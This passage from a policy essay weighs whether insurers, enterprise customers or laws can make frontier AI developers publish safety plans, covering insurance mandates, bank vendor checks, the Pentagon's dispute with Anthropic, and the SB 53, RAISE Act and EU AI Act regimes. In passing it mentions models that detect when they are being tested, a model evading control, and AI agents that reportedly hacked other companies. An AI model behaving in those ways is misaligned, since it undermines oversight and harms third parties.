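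The developer has to pay the rest of the loss itself. If it has the money and knows the odds, the safeguard saves it about $19 million a year on the uninsured part, so it will buy the safeguard without prompting. If it could lose only $1 billion before going bankrupt, that saving drops to $2 million, and it probably won't buy the safeguard. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* makes the general point that once damages would bankrupt a company and exhaust its insurance, the company has no financial reason to care whether the harm gets worse.

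A rich developer can make the same mistake if it is overconfident. If it thinks the risk is a tenth of its true size, it will value the safeguard at about $2 million instead of $19 million. An insurer with a more realistic estimate could correct this, but only if it stood to lose enough to make the effort worthwhile.

Premiums for a risk like this would be much higher than the expected payout, because insurers charge extra for uncertainty. Trout's contacts in the industry thought a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover might cost 6% to 10% of the limit each year. For $300 million of cover, that is $18 million to $30 million, compared with an expected payout of $1.5 million. If the insurer cut the premium by 40%, in line with the fall in risk, the developer would save $7 million to $12 million a year, enough to make the safeguard worth buying. So even a modest policy could give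 a developer a strong reason to be safer, provided the developer could convince the insurer that the safeguard works.

### The proposal for a mandate and a mutual

Trout doesn't expect the market to produce the right kind of insurance by itself. Developers who underestimate a risk won't pay to insure it, and insurers don't like covering disasters with no record of past losses. Trout therefore recommends a law requiring the few frontier developers to insure against specific catastrophes, such as the failure of critical infrastructure or harm from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Each developer would need cover of perhaps $2 billion or more, and insurers could not exclude the dangers that policies usually leave out.

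The law would also forbid developers from meeting the requirement through a captive, an insurance company owned by the business it insures. Large technology companies already have captives. A captive is unlikely to challenge its parent company, and Trout expects it to do little or nothing about overconfidence or the race for customers.

Ordinary insurers probably wouldn't offer this much cover. Trout thinks the market would start to fail somewhere above $500 million. The government would therefore encourage developers to set up a mutual, which could return surplus premiums to them and borrow their engineers. If they couldn't agree on one, the government would make insurers form a joint pool, at a higher price. Either way, one institution would insure nearly all frontier developers and focus solely on studying and preventing AI catastrophes.

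This would solve part of the problem in the example. The safeguard would save the insurer $4 million a year on a $2 billion policy, which is still less than the safeguard's cost, but the insurer could insist on it because developers couldn't go to a more lenient competitor. A mutual would have a further reason to insist, since its owners would also bear the damage to the industry's reputation.

A broader law would do less to make insurers act as regulators. If it required many AI companies to carry about $100 million of cover each for all sorts of harm, insurers would compete for the business, exclude catastrophes where they could, and wait for claims before studying the risk closely.

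*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a later report by Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), also includes a mutual for frontier developers among the institutions that might cover the largest risks, along with catastrophe bonds and government backstops. Its 37 listed authors include people from Anthropic, OpenAI and several insurers, though being listed does not mean that they or their employers endorse all of it.

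A mandate weakens the claim that insurers can press developers from outside government. In Trout's plan, lawmakers would decide who must have insurance, how much, against which risks and from whom. Insurers would add expertise and could change their demands faster than a legislature can, but they would have little power over catastrophic risk until a government gave it to them.

### Electricity and nuclear power

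Advocates of AI insurance like historical precedents. Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, go back to Benjamin Franklin's fire insurance in Philadelphia, which rewarded people for building more safely. (Dattani and Kvist co-founded AIUC, and Dattani is also on METR's board.)

Electricity is a closer match, because it was a new technology whose dangers insurers didn't yet understand. In 1894, insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories, which tests products against written safety standards and lets manufacturers put its mark on those that pass. Insurers also wrote many of the early fire prevention standards, which builders, courts and lawmakers later adopted. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues want a similar body to write standards for AI agents, with accredited auditors to check compliance, so that insurers can consult an audit before setting premiums.

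This is an encouraging precedent for published safety plans, because a standard has to be available to the companies expected to meet it. But a cable that passes a test today will behave much the same next year, whereas AI developers release new models every few months, and some models can detect when they are being tested. A mark on an AI system would therefore mean less than one on a cable, and auditors would have to keep renewing it.

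Trout relies most on the precedent of nuclear power. American utilities were reluctant to build reactors without affordable insurance, and insurers wouldn't sell it. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which settled who would be liable, required operators to carry insurance and promised government money for losses beyond that coverage. Insurers then pooled their resources in what became American Nuclear Insurers (ANI).

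American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) employs nuclear engineers, regularly inspects reactors and adds a surcharge to premiums based on what they find. Its ratings tend to agree with the federal regulator's, which suggests that it can tell safer plants from more dangerous ones. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious core damage about once in every 400 years of running a reactor, whereas the leading government study had estimated once in 20,000. A 1992 review of actual accidents by the federal regulator showed that the insurers' figure was more accurate. That is impressive, although insurers have a reason to guess high whatever the true risk is.

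ANI's inspections did not prevent the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, and nobody can know whether they prevented other accidents. After the meltdown, the operators realized that a disaster at one plant could ruin them all. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect each other's plants, and a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL). An operator must belong to INPO to buy insurance from NEIL, and INPO's inspections affect the operator's premiums. INPO mostly relies on peer pressure, but when one utility ignored its warnings, INPO shared them with the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

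Trout takes this as evidence that mutuals work better than ordinary insurers. That may be right, but the mutual was only one of several things that changed after 1979. The operators had just been badly frightened, INPO was new, and the federal regulator could revoke their licenses. Since 1975, the law had also required every operator to help pay for a major accident at any plant. That shared liability hadn't made them police each other, which suggests that AI developers might also wait for an accident before forming a mutual.

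### The skeptics and cyber insurance

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, two insurance law scholars, think that enthusiasts give insurers too much credit. In their view, most of what insurers do about risk only limits the carelessness that insurance itself creates. If a driver becomes less careful after buying insurance, and a deductible restores some of that care, the driver is still no safer than before. They also argue that an insurer's rivals can benefit from its safety work. Trout accepts much of this. A mandate and a single insurer are meant to solve the problem with rivals, and Trout notes that even the skeptics agree that specialized insurers can be quite effective at reducing losses.

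Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, apply similar doubts to AI. Their main evidence comes from cyber insurance, which is probably the best comparison because it also deals with software, changing threats and a shortage of reliable data. They argue that insurers will struggle to tell careful AI developers from careless ones, as they have struggled to tell which companies have good cybersecurity. They also found that cyber insurers sometimes reduced their clients' legal exposure by hiring lawyers who kept damaging findings about a breach confidential, which can save the insurer money but make another breach more likely.

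Trout replies that cyber insurers have priced the risk fairly well overall. The NotPetya attack cost insurers about $3 billion in 2017, yet American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of that year's premiums in claims. Losses jumped in 2020 and 2021, but Trout blames the pandemic, which sent millions of people to work from home on badly protected computers. Profits show only that insurers as a group charged high enough premiums and excluded enough risks, not that their clients became more secure. Trout also concedes that the figures are weak evidence of how well insurers price any one company's risk.

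Trout also argues that insurers don't need precise prices. They can refuse to cover companies that lack a basic precaution, as they did with multi-factor authentication. Even a crude premium, based on a developer's size and the industries it sells to, would make risky activity more expensive and might slow it down. Both points are fair, but neither approach would do much to encourage good safety plans. Insurers can easily check for a basic precaution, but they can't easily check a plan for controlling AI that exceeds human ability. And if the premium depends only on size and industry, a developer with an excellent plan pays the same as one with none.

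The complaint about lawyers is harder to answer. In a reply to Schwarcz and Wolff published by the Institute for Law & AI, an AIUC employee leaves open whether insurers will spread good practice or merely shield their clients with "legal maneuvering". Trout proposes strict liability, which makes a developer pay for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Lawyers then have less to gain from hiding evidence of carelessness, and preventing accidents becomes the better way to save money.

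The OECD article raises a different worry. Before the 2008 financial crisis, insurers guaranteed complicated mortgage investments they couldn't properly assess, which made those investments more attractive to buyers. An AI insurer that didn't understand its client's models could do similar damage, because customers might take the policy as proof that somebody had checked the models.

### How insurance could lead to a published plan

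Most of the process this argument describes would take place in private. An insurer with a lot to lose would ask how the developer tests its models and what it would do if it lost control of them. The developer would have to write down its answers, which may be the first time anyone has made it do so. The insurer might then demand changes and send inspectors. The developer could end up with a much better plan, but the public might never see it.

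In the nuclear power industry, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) usually keeps its safety ratings private. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, embarrassing information about both companies began to come out, and other operators pressed them to settle before more did. A mutual insurer owned by AI developers could also try to keep bad news private, since its members would share the damage.

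Under a negligence rule, where a company pays only if it was careless, an insurer might advise a developer against publishing a safety plan, since victims' lawyers could use a broken promise as evidence. Detailed plans could also raise the standard of care that courts expect of every developer, and an insurer that covered the whole industry would then have to pay more claims. Strict liability would weaken both reasons, because the developer would owe damages whether or not it had published a plan.

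Standard-setting is the step most likely to produce a public document. Developers' insurers could publish a list of questions that any safety plan must answer, such as what evidence would make the company stop training a model. They could also require developers to publish their answers as a condition of cover. Trout's mandate doesn't include that condition, but lawmakers could add it in one sentence, or insurers could lobby for a separate law requiring publication. Auto insurers lobbied in a similar way for airbags, which they wanted in every new car but could not make manufacturers install.

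## The case that enterprise customers can require safety information

Business customers already supply much of AI developers' revenue, whereas insurers would probably need a legal mandate to gain much power over catastrophic risk. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, put Anthropic's annualized revenue in June at $47 billion, 80% of it from enterprises. More than 1,000 customers had contracts above $1 million a year. Large companies routinely question their suppliers before signing, so they could ask about safety plans as part of that process.

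### How a bank checks a frontier model

Vendor due diligence means the checks a buyer makes on a supplier before signing or renewing a contract. Banks are especially thorough, partly because regulators require it. FS-ISAC, a nonprofit through which financial companies share information about cyber threats, offers them a workbook for vetting AI suppliers. Its *Generative AI Vendor Risk Assessment Guide* (2024), whose contributors include staff of Goldman Sachs, Wells Fargo and Mastercard, explains how to use the workbook.

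Suppose a bank wants a frontier model to answer its customers' questions. A risk manager first rates the project from 1 to 3 in five areas, such as whether the model will handle confidential data and how much the bank's operations will depend on it. The highest rating decides how many questions the supplier has to answer. The supplier might get only the basic set for a research experiment, but would get the full set for a model that writes to the public, with extra questions on matters such as data retention, activity logs and how the supplier manages changes.

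The questions fall into seven categories: general information, data privacy, model training and validation, information security, technical integration, the supplier's own suppliers, and legal compliance. The workbook doesn't score the answers, so each bank has to decide how much risk to accept.

Certificates can shorten this work. In a SOC 2 report, an independent auditor assesses a company's controls over matters such as security, confidentiality and keeping the service available. ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, is the equivalent for managing AI. To earn the AI certificate, a company has to show that it assigns responsibility for AI risks, assesses them and reviews its own performance. An auditor can confirm all of this without deciding whether a particular model is dangerous. (AIUC-1, a newer standard, deals specifically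 with AI agents.)

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, bases its AI questionnaire on a set of controls that incorporates both ISO standards, according to its *AICM and AI-CAIQ FAQ* (2025). The latest version, the *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026), covers areas such as governance, security, privacy and operational resilience.

Next comes the contract. A developer's standard terms tend to protect the developer. An archived version of Anthropic's commercial terms, for example, makes the customer responsible for judging whether the model's outputs suit its purposes. A large buyer can ask for better. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for US federal agencies, proposed its own clause for AI contracts. Under GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), suppliers would have to:

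- report security incidents within 72 hours
- tell the government within seven days of finding that a change had materially weakened safety guardrails affecting lawful use
- make a reasonable effort to offer 30 days for evaluating a major new model before withdrawing the old one
- let the government run its own tests, including tests of safety, at any time

A private buyer could copy most of these terms.

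FS-ISAC recommends that banks repeat the assessment periodically. A bank that reviews its supplier only once a year may be using a model it has never assessed if the supplier changes models between reviews. *Building AI for the Financial Sector*, published by AFME, a trade body for European financial markets, warns vendors that a bank may decline or block a software release if it hears about a new AI feature too late.

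A buyer's power at renewal depends on whether it can switch to another supplier. GSA's draft would require suppliers to let the government export its data in open formats, then delete their own copies and certify the deletion. Without terms like these, switching may be too expensive for a customer, and the developer will know that.

### What buyers ask about

Few buyers publish their questions, but the GovAI Coalition does. This is a group of American public agencies, separate from the research organization GovAI, and it asks AI vendors to complete a standard form. The GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems* has 24 boxes to fill in. Two are for the names of the vendor and the product. The other 22, sorted by their main subject, divide as follows:

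| Main subject | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| Performance and reliability | 7 |
| What the product is and does | 5 |
| Bias and how users can report problems | 4 |
| Data and security | 2 |
| Explanations and accessibility | 2 |
| Relevant laws | 1 |
| Responsible AI strategy | 1 |
| Catastrophic risk | 0 |
| Plans for more capable AI | 0 |

A few questions could go in a different row, but none belongs in the last two. The closest to fitting there is the request for links to the vendor's "responsible AI strategy". A frontier developer could respond with a link to its safety framework, but a developer with no plan for very powerful AI could answer just as easily.

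Banks seem to have similar priorities. In 2025, AFME drew up eight requests to vendors with input from several global banks. Most are about telling banks about AI features, giving them notice and letting them switch the features off. One is about how vendors use the banks' data, and none is about catastrophes or long-term plans. FS-ISAC's seven categories also have no heading for either subject.

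The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, observes that national governments lead on catastrophic risk while state and local governments deal with everyday uses of AI. A bank's risk manager is responsible only for the bank's losses. If the bank insists on a safety plan before buying, it bears the cost of the delay, while other people get nearly all the benefit of a more careful developer.

Customers who ask for information also don't always get it. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, examined 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed 19 vendors and public officials. Of the 39 vendors, 22 disclosed little or nothing about training data. Twenty-one gave no performance results, although most of those named a measure they might have reported. When the coalition asked about responsible AI strategy, many vendors left the box blank, supplied a broken link or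 wrote that the work was in progress.

The interviews help explain this. Many vendors treated the form as advertising, and the coalition mainly checked that they had completed it, not that their answers were right. Officials often lacked the expertise to judge technical answers, so they relied on certificates such as SOC 2. All the vendors interviewed worked for companies of 200 people or fewer. Frontier developers have more staff and documents to draw on, but they also risk more by answering frankly.

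### How a common requirement could spread

The GovAI Coalition is nevertheless the best evidence for what buyers can do together. According to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*, the city's staff found vendors hesitant to answer questions about privacy and data use, as did colleagues in other agencies. About 50 agencies met in November 2023, and four months later they published the FactSheet. By August 2025 the coalition had more than 850 member agencies. Kuehnert and colleagues report that hundreds of vendors have used the form, and that completing it has become an initial requirement for vendors who want to join the coalition or sell to its members. An effort begun by a few city employees thus put the same questions to hundreds of vendors within about two years, without a new law.

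SOC 2 audits are a more established precedent. Software companies generally pay for them because business customers expect them, and a startup without a report can lose a sale. If customers came to expect safety plans too, developers would have a commercial reason to write them. However, customer demand has not made the full SOC 2 reports public, since companies normally share them only under confidentiality agreements.

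Buyers can also reach developers they have no contract with. Many companies use frontier models through other firms' software, and FS-ISAC's basic set of questions already covers which underlying model a vendor uses. Under GSA's proposed clause, revised in June 2026, the main contractor would have to pass specific obligations on to its suppliers, including the company that trained the model, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Trout and colleagues note that three model providers account for more than 80% of deployments across the whole market. If thousands of buyers passed on the same question about safety plans, most of those requests would reach the same three companies, which might well find it easier to publish one answer than to reply to everybody.

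Buyers also have a self-interested reason to ask about safety plans. As part of ordinary business continuity planning, a bank that depends on a model needs to know when the developer might restrict or withdraw it, and how much notice the bank would get. The developer couldn't answer fully without saying what it would do if the model failed its safety tests.

The risk is that customers would prefer less safe plans. A bank might feel safer with a developer that promised never to withdraw a model than with one that explained when it would. Customer pressure could then weaken developers' safety commitments even as it increased disclosure.

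### An example of bargaining power

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a Bloomberg figure of $16.8 billion for Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or about $67 billion a year. At that rate, a customer with a $50 million contract provides about 0.07% of revenue. At June's rate of $47 billion a year, the same customer provided about 0.1%.

The table shows what happens as more buyers of this size make the same demand. The last column assumes that each buyer has a 20% chance of leaving if Anthropic refuses. The bottom row assumes that enterprises still provide 80% of revenue.

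| Who makes the demand | Yearly revenue at stake | Share of total | Expected loss from refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 buyer | $50 million | 0.07% | $10 million |
| 20 buyers | $1 billion | 1.5% | $200 million |
| 100 buyers | $5 billion | 7.4% | $1 billion |
| Buyers providing a quarter of enterprise revenue | $13.4 billion | 20% | $2.7 billion |

Suppose Anthropic believes that publishing a full safety plan would cost it $500 million a year, mostly in legal exposure. Its break-even point is 50 buyers, so it would refuse a demand from 20 but agree to one from 100. Publication is an unusually good subject for a joint demand because it costs the developer about the same whether one customer asks for it or a thousand do, while a discount costs more with every customer who gets it.

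This calculation somewhat overstates the buyers' leverage, because a developer that loses a customer also saves the cost of serving it. If that cost is half the contract price, it would take 100 buyers to reach the break-even point.

Growth also weakens them. Anthropic's revenue rose 45%, or about $5.2 billion, from the second quarter to the third. If all 100 buyers left, it would lose $1.25 billion a quarter, and at that rate of growth it could replace the lost revenue in about three weeks.

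The 20% is the least certain number. If no developer publishes a plan, a buyer can act on its threat only by giving up frontier models, and hardly any would. If one developer does publish, its rivals' customers can switch to it. A common requirement is therefore likely to work best after one company has published a plan, perhaps to win those customers. Buyers would also have to be careful about how they coordinate. Competing banks that agreed to boycott a supplier could face antitrust problems, so sharing a questionnaire is safer than jointly threatening a boycott.

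Some customers are large enough to matter on their own. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), an AI consultant described a client that had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses moving to cheaper models was "existential and, frankly, escalating". This supports the view that customers can put pressure on a developer, but these customers might leave because of price. A customer that switches to save money could easily end up with a developer that publishes less about safety.

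### What buyers have obtained

Customers have won substantial financial protection. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that the company's October prospectus discloses uncapped indemnities, which are contractual promises to cover the other side's losses of a stated kind, with no maximum amount. Companies don't make such open-ended promises lightly, so business customers evidently have some bargaining power over terms they care about.

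How much this helps safety depends on which losses the indemnities cover. AI developers commonly promise to protect business customers from copyright claims, but an indemnity limited to copyright would do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. A broader indemnity would give the developer a stronger reason to be careful. Either way, an indemnity pays for a loss after it happens, and the customer can be satisfied with it without knowing anything about the developer's safety plans.

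Buyers have had less success getting information. The Carnegie Endowment describes a public agency that was comparing translation products in a competitive bid. One vendor refused to disclose its software's accuracy, saying the figure was proprietary. Accuracy was the most basic fact the agency needed, so vendors could easily give the same reason for withholding something as sensitive as a safety plan.

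The federal government also had to back down after industry objected. GSA's March draft would have let the agency request system cards and any other information it needed to evaluate a system's risks, while requiring it to keep confidential material private. The June version says that contractors need not disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets. That exemption is reasonable in itself, but a developer might argue that parts of its safety plan were trade secrets too. GSA took comments on the revision until August 3.

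As of December 2026, no documented case has come to light in which a business customer's demand led a frontier developer to publish a safety framework, risk report or safety plan. The closest example is the GovAI Coalition's registry of completed FactSheets. In an earlier version of the form, *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems*, the coalition warned vendors that it might publish their answers, and it has since published many of them. The answers describe products, often in little detail. Contract talks are private, so a customer may have influenced a published safety document without outsiders knowing.

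### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In the best-documented case of a large customer using its power over a frontier developer's safety policy, the customer tried to loosen that policy. Anthropic's contracts barred the US military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance. The Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused. Nolan recounts that in February 2026 President Trump said he had directed every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. The department also labeled the company a supply chain risk.

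The department applied the label under a 2018 law that lets an agency bar a supplier from its contracts and also stop other contractors from using that supplier in their work for the agency. Congress defined the risk as the danger that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise manipulate a product to disrupt its use.

On September 25, a D.C. Circuit panel accepted the government's argument that it couldn't depend on Claude, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority noted that Anthropic admits to building restrictions into the model, and that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract barred Claude's use in a military operation already under way. The majority found that the department had given Anthropic a fair chance to respond.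 It also rejected the company's free speech claim, holding that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because the company favored more regulation of AI.

Anthropic argues that the department's action was arbitrary, went beyond the 2018 law and violated the Constitution. On October 13 it asked the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the petition, in which Anthropic says the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive. The company also says the secretary skipped the notice that Congress required.

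Judge Karen Henderson sided with Anthropic in her dissent. In August, a federal district court in California had largely ruled for the company over a parallel designation, finding that the government had retaliated against it and violated its First Amendment rights. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted on November 20 that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, since it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

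The Pentagon's worry seems a fair reason not to buy Claude, because an army can't easily plan around a tool that may refuse an order. It is a weaker reason to treat Anthropic like a saboteur, since the company had stated its limits openly in the contract. Critics want developers to treat safety plans as Anthropic treated these limits, by writing down specific commitments and keeping them under pressure, but its customer regarded the limits as a defect. Other developers have seen this, and whichever side wins in court, executives who expect to sell to the military now have a reason to keep such promises vague.

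No bank could do what the Pentagon did, and few businesses want a model for autonomous weapons, so the case may be weak evidence about ordinary customers. Anthropic has also survived so far, and its revenue was still growing fast in the third quarter, months after the president's order. A developer with so many customers can refuse a single customer's demands, whether for fewer safeguards or more.

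Suppliers can also act together to oppose a customer's terms. GSA's March draft would have given the government a license to use AI systems for "any lawful Government purpose", and would have forbidden those systems to refuse requests because of a supplier's discretionary policies. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, an account by another law firm, describes the Pentagon dispute as part of the draft's background. The draft would have applied to AI suppliers across federal contracting, and many objected. In June GSA replaced the broad license with one limited to each contract's purposes.

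## The case that only law makes developers publish

Employees, insurers and customers can penalize a developer for keeping its safety plans secret, but they cannot forbid secrecy. Skeptics of private pressure therefore expect developers to publish only what suits them until a law requires more.

### Why a developer might wait for a law

Most of the benefit of a published safety plan goes to people outside the company, while the company takes on nearly all the legal and competitive risk. Researchers can find mistakes in the plan, governments can prepare for the dangers it describes, and everyone is safer if the company fixes the mistakes.

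When one developer publishes a safety plan, others can benefit without paying for it, which economists call free-riding. Suppose five developers share a reputation, and each published plan slightly lowers the chance of a disaster that would hurt all five. Publishing a plan costs a developer $500 million and is worth $1 billion to the industry, or $200 million to each company. A developer that publishes therefore loses $300 million, however many others publish, so none of them does. If a law made all five publish, each would pay $500 million and gain $1 billion in benefits. The numbers are invented, but a company in this position might refuse to publish a plan and still sincerely support a law requiring it to.

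Private pressure has a similar weakness, because a researcher who resigns or a bank that refuses to buy bears the loss alone. A company can also withdraw any concession these groups win when it becomes expensive to keep, as four leading developers did with their commitments to pause.

Anthropic has made part of this argument itself. In a 2025 letter supporting SB 53, a California bill on AI transparency, it warned that without the law, developers "could face growing incentives to dial back their own safety and disclosure programs" (quoted in California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025). California's legislators also found that voluntary publication had fallen short, writing in the text they passed that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient" to protect the public (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

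Neither Anthropic nor the legislators claimed that only law works. According to the same finding, the major developers had already made publishing safety frameworks an industry practice. Anthropic had published the first one two years before SB 53 passed. The skeptics' case is stronger when limited to reluctant companies and to willing ones whose promises have started to cost them money.

### What three laws require

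California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 in September 2025. New York's version is the State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in its final form in March 2026. The EU's AI Act sets companies' duties, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives them a detailed way to meet those duties. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes the Commission's enforcement powers.

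| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the fullest duties | Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", by default those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations |
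| What they publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | The same | Summaries of their framework and model reports, where necessary to assess or reduce the risk |
| What they file with an authority | Summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports | The same, plus a statement of who owns the company | The full framework and model reports; incident reports |
| What they may remove from the public version | Trade secrets, and details that would harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security | The same | Sensitive commercial information, and details that would weaken safeguards |
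| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Commission able to enforce since August 2, 2026 |

### California: honest, but as vague as the company likes

SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company approaches ten topics, including its thresholds for identifying dangerous abilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and its protection of unreleased models from theft. The law covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious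 crime by an unsupervised model, or a model evading control.

DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) predicted that SB 53 would be the broadest public transparency law for AI developers in the United States. But the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures", as the Assembly committee noted, so a company with weak safeguards can comply by describing them accurately.

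Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek penalties from a large developer that makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk or breaks its own framework. That improves on a voluntary promise, but it also gives the company a reason to promise little, because a vague commitment is hard to break. A developer can also rewrite its framework at any time, even to weaken its commitments, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 was already in force in February 2026 when Anthropic dropped its promise to keep its own risk acceptable whatever its rivals did.

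The fines are small. A $1 million penalty equals about eight minutes of revenue for Anthropic, which takes in about $67 billion a year. A penalty that size wouldn't make a developer publish something if doing so would cost it $500 million. Large companies usually obey disclosure laws anyway, because open defiance would hurt their standing with judges, regulators and customers, and that probably matters more than the fine.

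The public sees least about how developers use their own models internally. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. They would cover a company that has handed much of its safety research to AI, where a published plan would be most useful. The company's framework must publicly explain how it manages such risks, but outsiders can't read what the assessments found.

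### New York: a copy with a regulator attached

The RAISE Act repeats most of SB 53, sometimes word for word, but it requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles the ten topics. It also shortens the deadline for reporting a serious incident from 15 days to 72 hours. The law firm Davis Polk points out that, unlike SB 53, the act has no whistleblower protections.

New York's law also differs in giving a regulator room to ask for more. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises insurers and many banks, will administer the Act. It can consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" if they would help safety and transparency. The office could therefore propose, without new legislation, that developers publish a plan for much more capable AI. It has not yet begun its work, and a developer might well challenge such a rule in court as going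 beyond the Act.

Both states' laws may also face federal challenges. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an executive order that President Trump signed on December 11, 2025, directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". An executive order can't repeal a state law, but a court ruling or an act of Congress could override one, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law preempts it.

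### Europe: more detail, mostly for officials

The EU's code covers much more of a company's reasoning. Its safety and security chapter applies to models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones, whose failures could cause serious harm across the EU. A company that signs the code agrees to sort such risks into tiers, say what safeguards each tier would need, and estimate when it will build a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached.

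The company also writes a report for each new model, which must justify in detail why the risk is acceptable and name the foreseeable conditions in which that justification would fail. The report includes at least five random samples from each relevant test, so that officials can judge the results for themselves. It also describes how the company expects to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI.

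Developers can choose whether to sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, but they must obey the AI Act either way. The European Commission lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Microsoft among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta is not on the list, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

Critics could find answers to many of their questions in these documents, but they may never get to read them. Companies give the full versions to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. They have to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. A company could easily argue under that wording that a short summary is enough, or that none is needed.

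The EU can at least threaten a serious fine. Three percent of $67 billion is about $2 billion, though the Act uses the previous year's turnover, which would be much lower for a company growing as fast as Anthropic. Companies also have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

Nobody yet knows how strictly the Commission will enforce the Act. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October on an inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had hacked other companies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some lawyers doubt that the Act covers this conduct, because it has a research exemption. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that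 the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies on December 6 and that formal investigations could open that month. The inquiry is about an accident, so even a large fine might not lead either company to publish more about its safety plans.

### None of these laws requires an end-to-end plan

All three laws require safety frameworks and reports on individual models, but none requires a developer to explain how it will keep control of AI far more capable than people. SB 53 and the RAISE Act list the same ten topics, and a company could cover all ten by discussing only its current models.

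The EU code comes closer, because a company has to describe the safeguards for risk tiers it hasn't reached. But when it reviews its framework, it has to look only 12 months ahead. If AI research speeds up as much as some developers expect, a lot could happen in that time, and a conscientious company might write a good part of a plan. A less conscientious one could still comply without saying anything about what comes after the 12 months.

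METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) suggests that compliance might guarantee little. METR based it mainly on the EU code, with some material from SB 53, and warned that it did not believe the example "reduces risks to acceptable levels", or even that it was necessarily fully compliant.

### What investors are entitled to know

A company that sells shares to the public in the United States has a separate duty to discuss in its prospectus the material factors that make the investment risky. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. The court said in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that the materiality of an event that may never happen depends on both how likely it is and how much it would matter. A small chance of an enormous disaster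 can therefore be material, which helps explain why Anthropic's prospectus discusses human extinction.

Investors can enforce this duty themselves. If a prospectus contains a material falsehood or omits a required material fact, they can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. For a large share sale, the damages could be far higher than any penalty California or New York can impose.

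Securities law protects people from losing money on shares, whereas SB 53 excludes a fall in share value from its definition of damage, so the two laws cover largely different harms. A company has to warn investors in its prospectus that it may lose the ability to check its models, but it usually doesn't have to say what it would do if that happened.

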